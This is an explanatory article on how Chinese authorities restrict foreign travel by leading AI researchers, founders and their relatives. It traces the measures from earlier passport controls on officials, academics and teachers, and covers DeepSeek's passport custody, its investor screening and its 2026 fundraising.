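# How China protects and restricts its leading AI researchers and founders

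## Whose foreign travel did China control before it turned to private AI firms?

China's best-known artificial intelligence companies are private businesses, and until recently their founders and researchers could travel abroad much as other Chinese citizens do. That has been changing since early 2025. According to press reports, many based on anonymous sources, officials first advised leading AI figures to stay away from the United States, then required some of them to get consent before any foreign trip, and in September 2026 extended that requirement to some of their families. The people concerned work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The reports repeatedly name two employers, both based in Hangzhou. DeepSeek is a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with a reasoning model that anyone could download and run. Alibaba,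 the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, builds the Qwen family of models.

Before it turned to private AI firms, the government had used most of these controls for years on officials, state-company managers and scientists, and then on schoolteachers.

They are exceptions to a fairly open system. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that until 2002 anyone who wanted an ordinary passport had to assemble a thick file and pass a "political examination", and that late that year the police began moving toward issuing passports on demand. Foreigners and Chinese together made more than 697 million border crossings in 2025, a record, according to Guo Yongliang, a professor at the China People's Police University, in Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026). But Xinjiang and Tibet did not get the quick procedure, and in 2016 the Xinjiang authorities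 confiscated the passports they had already issued. More recently, Human Rights Watch found, police in dozens of other localities have made residents produce bank statements, employment contracts and several official approvals, often because the authorities associate the area with online fraud.

### Five forms of restriction

These measures differ greatly in who gives the order and what happens at the airport, though news coverage tends to call them all "travel bans". The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

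| Form | What it means | Who imposes it | Do border officers enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel guidance | Official advice to avoid a destination | A ministry or local officials, sometimes only by word of mouth | No |
| Travel reporting | A duty to tell the authorities about a trip beforehand, afterwards or both, without needing their consent | An employer or a government body | No |
| Prior approval | A requirement to get official consent before each trip | An employer, its Party committee or a government department | Not by itself |
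| Passport custody | An employer or public body holds the passport and releases it for approved trips | Usually the personnel office or the Party's organisation department | Not by itself, but nobody can leave without the document |
| Exit ban | A formal decision that a person may not leave China | A court, the police or another authority with the legal power | Yes |

Holding an employee's passport is legally different from banning that person from leaving the country. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers writing for the firm Han Kun, treat a missing approval or an unreturned passport as generally an internal administrative matter between a person and their employer. Border officers can enforce a restriction only after a competent authority has formally decided on it and notified the immigration service. Another authority can still impose an exit ban on someone whose employer has approved the trip.

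*China's expanding travel curbs are cutting off more state workers* (South China Morning Post, 2024) reports that employers register the names of restricted staff with the police who issue passports, and that under the rules police and border authorities receive constant updates to the list so that they can watch for unauthorised exits. A registered person who has not handed in their passport may therefore attract attention at the border, even though no one has banned them from leaving. For most people this does not arise, because their employer holds their passport.

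The Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping, a state research institute under the natural resources ministry, combines the milder measures in its 2019 rules on private trips abroad, *中国测绘科学研究院因私出国（境）管理暂行办法*. The institute registers three groups with the police: managers from division level up, retired senior officials, and staff whose posts give them access to state secrets. Registered staff may in principle take one private trip a year and other employees two, with some leeway for those who have close family abroad. "Core" secret-holders, the most sensitive category, generally get no permission to travel.

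An employee with clearance who wants a holiday abroad fills in a form giving the reason, destination and dates. Their department, the secrecy office, the discipline inspectors and the personnel office each give an opinion before a senior manager signs. The traveller then attends a secrecy briefing and collects their passport, which they must return within ten days of coming home. They must also report whether anyone abroad tried to recruit them. Changing the destination during the trip requires new approval.

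### Officials, executives, scientists and teachers

In 1999 Beijing told local governments to tighten the rules on private trips abroad by officials above a certain rank, to stop them from fleeing with embezzled funds or defecting, the South China Morning Post reports. A national rule on private travel by state personnel followed in 2003. Shanghai University of Electric Power's *上海电力大学特定身份人员因私出国（境）管理暂行办法* (2019) lists that rule as one of its legal bases. In 2014, two years into Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, the curbs spread to key state financial institutions and to the leaders of state companies and universities. The police and the Party's personnel department launched a joint drive against violators in 2015.

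According to the South China Morning Post's reading of dozens of published regulations, by 2024 the restrictions covered almost all civil servants, most employees of state-owned companies and state-owned financial institutions, and the leaders of universities and hospitals. Nobody has published a total. The newspaper places these people within a workforce of 167 million at urban "non-private" employers, but that figure is a very loose upper limit because the category also includes foreign-invested and shareholding companies.

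The Communist Party's 99 million members may not apply for a private passport without prior approval and must submit an itinerary for private trips, according to Radio Free Asia's *EXPLAINED* (2024), which relies on a post by the Party's discipline commission. A 2023 revision of the disciplinary code made it an offence to quietly change the route after getting approval. On their face, these rules apply to members regardless of employer, so a Party member at a private technology company would already have had to tell the Party about a trip abroad.

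Universities are the most relevant precedent for the later controls on private AI firms, because they employ the same kind of people as the AI laboratories. Their published rules cover staff well below the leadership. Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics' *浙江财经大学关于因私出国登记备案人员因私护照集中保管的暂行规定* (2018) requires passport custody for everyone ranked associate professor or above and anyone enrolled in a government talent programme. Rank or official recognition was enough, even at a school of accounting and economics. Zhejiang Normal University's *浙江师范大学教职工因私出国（境）管理规定* (2026), issued in April 2026, lists nearly the same categories. Radio Free Asia's *China slaps travel restrictions on teachers, banking sector staff* (2024) reports that an April 2023 notice at Wuhan University gave computer science faculty seven days to surrender any new passport. That was two years before the first reports of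 travel controls at private AI firms.

Official travel for research has at times become easier. The British Council, the UK's body for cultural relations, described guidance that let universities and research institutes plan their own academic trips without government approval for each one. In theory, an academic could find it easier to go abroad for a conference than for a holiday.

Scientists on classified work faced stricter terms, and from early in their careers. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which has close ties to the defence industry, set out its terms for graduate students in Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *南京航空航天大学涉密研究生管理办法（试行）* (2018). Those with access to secrets need approval to go abroad and must hand their travel documents back within seven working days of returning. After graduating they may in principle work only for government bodies,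 defence enterprises or businesses that are mainly publicly owned. A student who wants a job elsewhere has to stop classified work a year before graduation. The effect was to keep people who knew secrets inside the state sector, where an employer could go on supervising them. (How the secrecy law screens such staff is a subject of its own.)

Authorities in Fujian, Shandong and Inner Mongolia were telling schoolteachers to hand in their passports as early as 2018, Radio Free Asia found. A primary school teacher in Sichuan told the Financial Times that all teachers and public employees in her city had received the order, according to Firstpost's *Why China is asking school teachers to hand in their passports*. Restrictions can also be announced informally. One school told its teachers in a staff group chat that it would permit no overseas holidays for the time being, according to a New York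 Times report that Deccan Herald ran as *China tightens leash on foreign travel for govt employees*.

The authorities say that such measures prevent graft and protect state secrets, according to Human Rights Watch. Neither reason explains very well why they would apply to a primary school, so the measures seem to have had a broader purpose. The timing supports this interpretation. Ten current and former state employees told Reuters, in a report carried by The Japan Times (2023), that the curbs had widened since 2021 for reasons unrelated to COVID-19. They described shorter permitted trips, approvals that were harder to get and confidentiality training before departure. Reuters also reported closer scrutiny of state employees' foreign connections and linked the tightening to a campaign by Beijing against foreign influence.

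Local managers also have a strong incentive to refuse. One official in the southeast had already bought tickets to attend her son's graduation at Oxford when she learned that "there was no precedence for approving such requests", the South China Morning Post reports. In Mangya, a thinly populated county in Qinghai, the authorities pledged in 2024 that more than 1,000 officials, over 5 per cent of the population, would hold no travel documents.

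Exit bans work on a much smaller scale, and the figures are uncertain. An advocacy group quoted in The Jakarta Post's *China's exit bans multiply as political control tightens under Xi* (2023) estimated that "tens of thousands" of Chinese were under a ban at any one time, and counted 15 laws that provided for them. The same Reuters article reported an eight-fold rise between 2016 and 2022 in cases mentioning exit bans in the Supreme Court's database. This is evidence of growing use, but it counts cases rather than bans, and the database would miss any bans that never reached a judge. The count for foreigners is firmer, though surely incomplete. The academics Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen found 128 cases between 1995 and 2019, including 44 Canadians and 29 Americans.

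### Why private AI firms were different

Almost everyone subject to routine travel approval and passport custody worked for a public employer or belonged to the Party. The state could tell a ministry, bank or university to collect passports because it appointed the people who ran them. It had no such control over private AI companies. An associate professor of accounting at the finance university in Hangzhou had to deposit her passport with the personnel office, but the rule didn't cover an engineer training language models for Alibaba in the same city.

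Many Chinese AI researchers also studied or worked abroad, especially in the United States, and researchers in the field publish their results in English at international conferences and in international journals. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, for example, appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. Unlike nuclear physicists, whose posts required secrecy, AI researchers at private companies could build their careers on open papers and foreign contacts, and until recently the state had encouraged both.

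This is why a May 2026 Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, called it unusual to extend travel restrictions to private companies. Its anonymous sources said that officials were choosing people by their importance to the country, not simply by seniority or employer. They also said that some private-sector AI engineers had already been required to report their travel plans for some time, though they did not necessarily need approval.

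A body other than the employer has to choose individuals in this way, and three central agencies have a stake in the choice. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, drafts the five-year plans and houses the office that reviews foreign investment on security grounds. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles foreign trade and export controls, including controls on technology. Since 15 September 2026, a regulation known as Order No. 841 has also made it one of the authorities that can decide on an exit ban when a citizen's breach of technology-export rules may endanger industrial or technological security. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) sets policy for the technology industries and supervises several universities with defence ties, including the one in Nanjing. A separate body, the National Immigration Administration,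 runs border checks and answers to the Ministry of Public Security.

Besides embezzlement and defection, officials had reason to worry that private executives could be arrested abroad. On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the telecoms company Huawei and daughter of its founder, at Vancouver airport. The United States wanted her extradited on charges, which she denied, that she had misled a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, which Canada and its allies regarded as retaliation. Meng spent almost three years in Vancouver, mostly under a form of house arrest, until she reached an agreement with American prosecutors in September 2021 and flew home. China freed the two men at the same time.

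Chinese officials reportedly still think of Meng's case when they consider foreign travel by AI founders. Huawei is a private company too, and the danger to Meng came from a foreign warrant, which she could not have prevented however loyal she was. Advice to stay out of the United States would not have protected her either, because she was changing planes in Canada on her way from Hong Kong to Mexico.

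## What travel limits have been reported for AI founders and researchers?

The earliest reported travel advice to Chinese AI founders, which The Wall Street Journal described on 28 February 2025, covered the United States and its allies. On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some people at private AI companies now needed permission for any trip abroad. On 28 September it reported that the authorities had begun to require permission for trips by some of their families too.

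Nearly everything the public knows about these controls comes from those three articles, and all three rely on anonymous sources.

| | Wall Street Journal, February 2025 | Bloomberg, May 2026 | Bloomberg, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Leading AI founders and researchers, and executives in other sensitive industries such as robotics | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives |
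| Who gives the order | Authorities in Shanghai, Beijing, Zhejiang and other technology hubs | Unnamed government agencies | Unnamed government agencies |
| What they require | Avoid the US and its allies unless necessary; report before and after any trip | Get approval before any trip abroad | Get approval before any trip abroad, even a short one |
| Reason | Mainly leaks of confidential information and detention of executives | Leaks of technology | Leaks of technology; no specific reason for including families |
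| Sources | "People familiar with the matter" | "People familiar with the matter", number not given | "People familiar with the matter", two of whom said that several people had received notice |
| Replies | White House and China's State Council Information Office did not immediately answer Reuters | None from MIIT, Alibaba or DeepSeek | None from MIIT |

### Advice to stay away, and a debriefing for those who went

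In early 2025, officials were telling executives to avoid travel to the United States and its allies unless absolutely necessary. The Journal's sources said officials gave this advice in technology hubs including Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

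The authorities advised AI leaders to avoid US travel but did not ban it outright. Executives who decided to travel had to report their plans before leaving and, once home, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met, as Timsina (2025) wrote in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, a Reuters summary of the Journal's article. These requirements would probably deter many people from going, even without a ban.

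The authorities reportedly had two main worries. Travelling experts might reveal confidential information about China's progress in AI, and a foreign government might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip between Washington and Beijing. The Journal compared the second danger to the case of Meng Wanzhou. A government that mainly feared arrests could restrict travel only to countries likely to arrest a Chinese executive at Washington's request, but one that feared leaks would have reason to restrict travel everywhere, because a researcher can give away a training method in any country.

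The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel*, an account of the Journal's article, says the authorities also feared that American companies might obtain Chinese technology through acquisitions or licences, and that skilled people might emigrate. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* includes the loss of intellectual property to American companies among the authorities' fears. Timsina and The Asia Business Daily, summarising the same Journal article, mention neither concern, so the evidence for these is thinner than for leaks and arrests. An acquisition of the kind the authorities reportedly feared soon followed, when Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal.

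The Journal also reported that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, turned down an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It said an unnamed founder of another major AI start-up cancelled a visit to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. If that is right, officials were intervening before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, so the company's sudden fame could not have started the practice, though it may have made it more common.

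Bloomberg's later reporting partly supports the Journal's account, since its sources also mentioned an existing requirement to report foreign trips. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the two newsrooms spoke to different people. Bloomberg is the only original source for the stricter rules that followed.

### Permission for every trip

Under the rule Bloomberg described in May 2026, the people covered need approval before they leave China, and Bloomberg did not limit this to particular destinations. A researcher would have to ask before attending a workshop in Singapore and, it seems, before taking a holiday in Thailand. This is stricter than the 2025 advice, which a founder could ignore and travel after reporting the trip.

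The Bloomberg article, carried by The Straits Times, described the travel restrictions as already under way. It said officials had told some founders, researchers and executives that the restrictions would apply to them, but it did not name the agencies involved. Bloomberg's reporters faxed MIIT, the industry ministry, which did not respond. They may have chosen MIIT because they had heard it was involved, or only because it is responsible for the technology industries.

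It is therefore hard to tell who decides on an application. The Journal's sources had described instructions in particular cities and one province. Bloomberg wrote in September that relatives needed approval "from Beijing", but journalists often use "Beijing" to mean the Chinese government in general. A central ministry may now make the decisions, or local officials may still handle them under central guidance.

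Bloomberg's sources said a key goal of the policy was to prevent technology leaks. Its article doesn't mention the risk of arrest abroad, which was prominent in the Journal's. This difference fits the new rule's wider reach, since a ban on visiting America's allies would have dealt with most of that risk.

The sources said that the Manus affair and the rule were not necessarily linked, though the timing suggests they could be. *20억달러 인수 뒤집고 출국까지 통제… 중국의 AI 인재 ‘방어전’*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, reports that in April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta and Manus to unwind their deal, and the authorities began requiring private technology firms to get approval before taking American capital. The report about researchers' travel came a month later. The affair could explain why officials tightened the controls in 2026, but they had been discouraging trips to the United States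 since at least 2024, well before Meta bought Manus.

### How officials choose people

Travel rules for professors at state universities go by rank, so a professor can usually look up whether they apply. For the AI companies, Bloomberg's sources said that the authorities add people to a list based on how critical they judge each person to be to the country. Seniority and place of work still seem to count, but neither is decisive.

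If the aim is to protect know-how, it makes sense to restrict people based on what they know rather than their rank or employer. The person who best understands how a laboratory trains its models may be a young engineer with no management title, while a sales vice-president may know little that a foreign competitor would want. A rule based on rank would restrict the vice-president and miss the engineer, and one based on employer would restrict everyone at the firm, including people who have nothing to do with its models.

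Selecting individuals also means that people cannot know in advance whether the rule will apply to them. Two colleagues with the same job title might have quite different freedom to travel. A researcher considering a more important post at a Chinese laboratory would have to guess whether she might then need permission to go abroad. Bloomberg could not establish how far down the hierarchy the restrictions reached or which jobs the authorities might add.

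No one has reported who carries out the assessments. The agencies would presumably need the companies' help, because outsiders would struggle to tell which of several hundred engineers had made the important contribution to a model. It is also unknown whether Alibaba or DeepSeek supplied any names, whether people can challenge their inclusion, and whether they come off the list when they change jobs or their knowledge goes out of date. AI methods change quickly, so a researcher who left a laboratory two years ago may know little about how it trains its current models.

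In September, Bloomberg's sources said officials planned to add relevant people to the list over time. This makes the two Bloomberg reports difficult to compare, because someone the rule did not affect in May could have come under it by autumn.

### Spouses and children

Bloomberg reported in September that direct relatives of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval before going abroad, even for a short trip (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). Government agencies had recently begun to inform the people affected, who included prominent start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies in AI-related fields. Two of the sources said that departments had already notified "several people". Neither of Bloomberg's articles gives a more precise figure.

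The family rule may apply to a narrower group than the rule for researchers. In May Bloomberg wrote about people whose work the state considered strategically important, and in September about executives whose work it considered paramount to state security. The second description sounds stricter, but both are Bloomberg's paraphrases and may not correspond to official categories. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the rule covered the families of everyone under restriction. However, the September article also included chip executives, whom the May article had not mentioned.

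Observers disagreed about how new this was. Rush Doshi, who directs the China Strategy Initiative at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote on X that he was shocked. When someone pointed out that China had long restricted travel by academics, he replied that the controls had become more institutionalised, covered more people and came amid other measures to stop technology from leaving China. He added that, as far as he knew, the state had never before extended them to relatives. *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*, an analysis from Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao reprinted by the Hong Kong site HK01, reports the exchange.

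Bloomberg's own article contradicts Doshi on the last point, reporting that the families of university researchers, nuclear scientists and state-company executives have faced similar restrictions for years. He may have been thinking only of private companies, where the practice does appear to be new. The agencies seem to have extended an existing method of controlling relatives' travel to people outside the state sector, much as they had done with prior approval a few months earlier.

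Bloomberg gave no reason for including families, as HK01 points out. The most likely reason is that relatives affect whether a researcher comes back. An executive has strong reasons to return if his wife and children are still in China, but if they travel with him, the family could decide to stay abroad. HK01 cites an August 2026 Reuters report that suggests how much families matter to such decisions. In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and technology firms, where they could do advanced research and stay close to their families. This evidence concerns engineers' decisions and doesn't show what Chinese officials were thinking.

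Fear of arrests is another possible explanation. A foreign government could pressure a founder through a son or daughter abroad to gain leverage over a Chinese company. Meng Wanzhou was a founder's daughter, although the American charges concerned her own work. Nobody has reported that officials used this argument in 2026, and Bloomberg's article is about the outflow of know-how.

Much about the family rule is unclear. "Direct relatives such as spouses and children" may or may not include parents, and Bloomberg does not distinguish between small children and adult ones, who may have their own careers outside AI. A child already at university abroad might need approval to return to campus after each visit home. The rule would also be difficult to apply to a spouse with a foreign passport, because the Chinese authorities could not treat it as one of their own documents.

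### What the sources left out

Bloomberg identifies its sources only as people familiar with the matter who wanted anonymity because the subject was sensitive. They could be officials, company staff or people whose own travel the rules restrict. Its May report does not give the number of sources, but its September report refers to "two of the people", which implies at least three.

The gaps in the sources' knowledge hint at who they were. They could describe what officials had told the people concerned, but not how many people had received the same message or where the limits lay. A founder who had just had such a conversation, or a colleague he had told, would know about that much. An official who kept the list would know more, though he might not share it. If the sources were mostly founders or their colleagues, their account of the requirement deserves more trust than their account of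 the government's plans and motives.

Neither Bloomberg article describes anyone who had asked for permission to travel, so there is no evidence about how long applications take or how often officials refuse them. The policy's effect depends on both. If officials approve almost every request within a few days, the rule is only a somewhat stricter version of the 2025 reporting duty. If they refuse or ignore most requests, it keeps people in China almost as effectively as a ban, even though Bloomberg stressed that the family rule was not an outright ban.

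The penalties for leaving without approval are also unknown. Someone on the list who does so is presumably defying the authorities, but a requirement to get approval is not in itself an exit ban. Bloomberg doesn't report whether the agencies share their list with the border police. They may not need to, because a founder whose company depends on government licences, contracts or approval for a stock-market listing has a lot to lose by angering officials, even if the border police don't stop them.

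Bloomberg also cites no law or written order. It treats the family restrictions as separate from the exit-ban rules in Order No. 841. Those rules took effect on 15 September 2026, the date of BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Bloomberg had first reported the approval requirement nearly four months earlier, so the requirement must originally have had another basis, or none in published law.

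### How later stories changed the May report

On the day Bloomberg's May article appeared, Reuters summarised it in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) and noted that it could not immediately verify the news. The next day, Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) relied on the same article. Both stories credit Bloomberg. Repeated coverage like this can make a single report look well established, but it is not further evidence that the rule exists.

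Some retellings also made the rule broader. According to the opening of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, China requires people working in AI at private firms to get travel approval, whereas Bloomberg had described selected individuals. The broader rule would cover far more people. Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's owner ByteDance, alone employs about 2,000 people, according to 이, including staff who process data as well as leading researchers.

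Coverage in the autumn of 2026 added little. One report in October repeated the approval rule without new sources. In a later Hindustan Times article, *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, several people who had recently arrived in Singapore cited the extension of the restrictions to relatives as a reason for not going back. One of them called the atmosphere in China "suffocating". However, they were referring to reports about the family rule, and the article does not describe any of them or their relatives having to ask for permission. Their remarks are good evidence that Chinese entrepreneurs abroad had heard the news and believed it, but do not confirm that it was accurate.

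The most consequential reported change is that employers across the industry were asking top engineers and researchers to surrender their passports, on the grounds that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. The Next Web attributes this to Bloomberg, but the version of Bloomberg's article in The Straits Times does not include it. That version mentions passports only once, to explain that state-owned companies are known to hold those of senior executives and Communist Party officials. For private AI firms, it describes a requirement to get approval to travel.

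The Next Web's article has other problems. It dates the start of DeepSeek's restrictions to 2026 but links them to the weeks after R1's release in early 2025. It also suggests that the controls are spreading to several thousand researchers but gives no source for that number. Finally, it calls the surrender of passports an informal exit ban, although the two are legally distinct.

Bloomberg did not report that companies across the industry were holding employees' passports. The Next Web probably merged Bloomberg's article with earlier reports about one company, DeepSeek, whose staff had reportedly begun handing in their passports in March 2025. Other private firms could still be holding passports. State employers have long required staff to get approval before travelling and to hand in their passports, and a private company under pressure from officials might well do the same.

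## Why is DeepSeek called a national treasure, and what followed from it?

The description comes from Osawa and Liu (2025), two journalists writing for The Information, an American technology news site. In *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, published on 14 March 2025, they wrote that DeepSeek's sudden fame had earned it a status "akin to national treasure". Theirs was also the first report that a private Chinese AI company was limiting its researchers' travel. Other outlets soon reported the comparison as an official title, and some attributed the company's travel limits to the government.

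### How DeepSeek became important to the government

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on 20 January 2025. Within a week its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that V3, the model on which R1 is based, had cost less than $6 million to develop, far less than American companies were spending. Investors began to doubt that AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed. The Information reported a $750 billion sell-off in shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips.

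The Chinese government had noticed Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, before any of this happened. On 21 January the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, reported on its front page that he had met Premier Li Qiang in Beijing to give his opinions on the draft government work report, the speech the premier delivers to the legislature each March. Officials must have invited him before R1 came out, presumably because of the company's earlier models. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) describes the invitation. It also cites, as evidence of high-level backing, the "National High-tech Enterprise" status that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had held since December 2023. The status brings tax breaks and research subsidies, but it is weak evidence of high-level backing because hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have it.

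On 17 February Xi Jinping held a rare meeting with the heads of large private companies and urged them to "show their talent", Reuters reported. Liang attended, the same month he turned down the invitation to Paris. Pony Ma of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and Huawei's founder Ren Zhengfei also attended, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. DeepSeek had about 130 employees, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, compared with about 200,000 at Huawei.

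Xi's invitation to that meeting was a public mark of favour, but it went to a group of executives and gave Liang no title. News reports on DeepSeek's fundraising in 2026 call him its founder and chief executive and mention no government post or state honour. Officials also had a practical reason to care about the company by March 2025, because local governments had begun building its models into their systems, The Decoder reported.

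### What The Information reported

Three people familiar with DeepSeek told Osawa and Liu of The Information that in recent weeks company executives had forbidden some employees who worked on AI models to travel abroad freely. Two other people said that the Zhejiang provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person.

High-Flyer enforced the travel limits by holding the passports of some key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval, according to NDTV's summary of a report by The Information. Chinese universities already used the same combination of prior approval and passport custody for their professors. Nobody has published the number of employees affected, but it cannot have been large, since the company had a staff of about 130.

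The stated purpose was to stop leaks of "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025) attributes those words to Kylie Robison, a reporter at The Verge, and says that three unnamed sources supported them. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* attributes almost the same words to The Information. Robison was probably summarising Osawa and Liu, who also had three sources for the travel limits, so her account shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

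Provincial officials screened potential investors even though DeepSeek was not looking for any. Nover's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Liang was turning investors away that month because he worried that outside money might change how the company worked. He may therefore have welcomed the screening. The Decoder suggested that the officials wanted to prevent leaks and unauthorised acquisitions, which would explain why they cared about the meetings themselves.

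Some retellings gave the province more power than The Information's sources had described. NDTV wrote that the government now played a direct role in deciding who could invest, but the sources had described only control over who got a meeting. When DeepSeek did raise money a year later, most of the investors had never met Liang in person.

The evidence for a warning to headhunters is much weaker. *China Limits Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at DeepSeek, Alibaba* (May 2026), from the Tunisian technology site Noqta, says that the Zhejiang authorities had told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek. It credits Bloomberg for the article as a whole but does not say how many sources support this claim, when the warning was issued or which firms received it. The warning is plausible, since provincial authorities were reportedly already deciding who could see the company's leaders, but it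 needs confirmation.

### How the comparison became an official title

Three days after The Information's article, Firstpost wrote that "the Xi Jinping-led administration" had labelled DeepSeek a national treasure. NDTV made the same claim in similar words. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* wrote more cautiously that some reports suggested China's leadership had used the phrase. Jain made the claim most boldly in *China Declares DeepSeek a National Treasure, Imposes Travel Ban on Engineers*.

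No official appears to have called DeepSeek a national treasure on the record. None of these writers named an official who had used the phrase, or cited a speech or document. Osawa and Liu did not attribute it to anyone either, and their wording, "akin to", shows that the comparison was their own. Official use would have had little legal meaning anyway. People use the Chinese equivalent, *guobao*, for giant pandas and museum pieces, and it gives a company no particular rights or duties.

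The other, more important change is in who restricted the researchers. The Information's sources said company executives did. ForkLog's headline attributed the restrictions to the Chinese authorities, and its article said High-Flyer had been "compelled" to store the passports. Jain's headline blamed China for a travel ban, although her opening sentence said DeepSeek was withholding the passports. The Decoder was more cautious than most, saying it was unclear whether management or the state had imposed the restrictions.

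It is reasonable to be unsure whether the government asked for DeepSeek's travel limits. The Next Web, covering the wider controls in May 2026, observed that such arrangements sometimes appear as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, and that the difference is blurred in practice. DeepSeek's executives acted within weeks of the official advice against travel to the United States, and soon after their founder had met China's president. They may have been following an instruction, guessing what officials wanted, or protecting the company for their own reasons. The three people who described the limits knew who had announced them, but may not have known whether anyone outside the company had asked for them.

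### Investors, rivals and departing researchers

Liang funded DeepSeek with his own money until 2026. Its first outside funding round, which closed in mid-June, raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation of over $50 billion. Liang put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to a Chinese account translated by the newsletter Sinocism (2026). The government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund contributed 1 billion.

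The terms kept Liang in control. Most outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages and leave it there for five years, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. They got no votes. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that only the state fund invested directly, kept its voting rights and avoided the lock-up. It draws on a Reuters story whose details Reuters could not independently verify.

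Despite these special terms, the fund cannot outvote Liang. At the reported valuation, its 1 billion yuan buys about 0.25 per cent of the company, and Liang owned nearly 90 per cent before the round. Mint reports that the fund had at one point planned to lead the round, so either Liang or someone in government decided on a much smaller role. The stake may still give officials a formal reason to ask for information about the company, though they may not need one.

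Liang does not seem to see himself as dependent on the state. In an unconfirmed transcript of a meeting with investors, he said that DeepSeek had to earn its living because "the government won't give me a single cent", according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. OpenAI had told the American government the opposite in March 2025, calling DeepSeek "state-subsidized". The state fund's later investment doesn't settle the dispute, because buying shares at the market price is not a subsidy.

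It is unclear who was allowed to invest in DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu, 2026), an insider account from the Chinese outlet "elsewhere", describes a "fund whitelist" and a requirement that all the money be in yuan. One prominent investor reportedly missed out because it had sold shares to backers in the Middle East. Sequoia's former China arm also stayed out, and the usual explanation was concern about the foreign investors in its funds. Much of this is hearsay, and Liu does not say who drew up the whitelist. Zhejiang officials could have been involved, given their earlier screening, but so could DeepSeek's founder, who had far more offers than he needed.

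The April 2026 rule on American capital was pushing the industry the same way. The Next Web names Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, but not DeepSeek, among the companies that had to follow it. A yuan-only round would have satisfied the rule whether or not officials had applied it to DeepSeek.

#### The condition on recruiting

Liu writes that Liang's most important requirement of investors was that they not poach DeepSeek's people or encourage them to start their own businesses. The Low Down's *How DeepSeek raised its 50 billion yuan round*, which summarises the same account, adds that investors were not to let other AI companies they had funded do so either. GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) presents this as a formal condition of investing but notes that nobody had independently verified it. Liu quotes no contract, so the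 requirement could be a binding clause or a request that investors eager to join the round were unlikely to ignore.

At a four-hour video meeting in mid-May, Liang reportedly told investors that team stability mattered more than money or resources and was the company's biggest risk. He also said DeepSeek was willing to help other companies, even rival model developers, as long as they did not poach its staff.

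Liang gives away his models and offers advice to competitors but guards his employees closely, probably because of their tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from experience and that papers, code and model weights do not convey. In the leaked transcript, he says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which means preparing the high-quality examples from which a model learns. A rival who downloads the model gets the result of that work, and could get some of the judgement behind it by hiring one of the researchers.

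DeepSeek had already lost some of those people. GMT Eight reports that Luo Fuli, a key contributor to V3, joined the phone maker Xiaomi in late 2025 to lead its AI models, which have since beaten DeepSeek's on several benchmarks. It adds that such departures contributed to DeepSeek's decision to raise money. The Information gave a different reason, that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" the company. Both could be true, since an expensive race gives a lab reason to spend more on computing and on keeping its staff.

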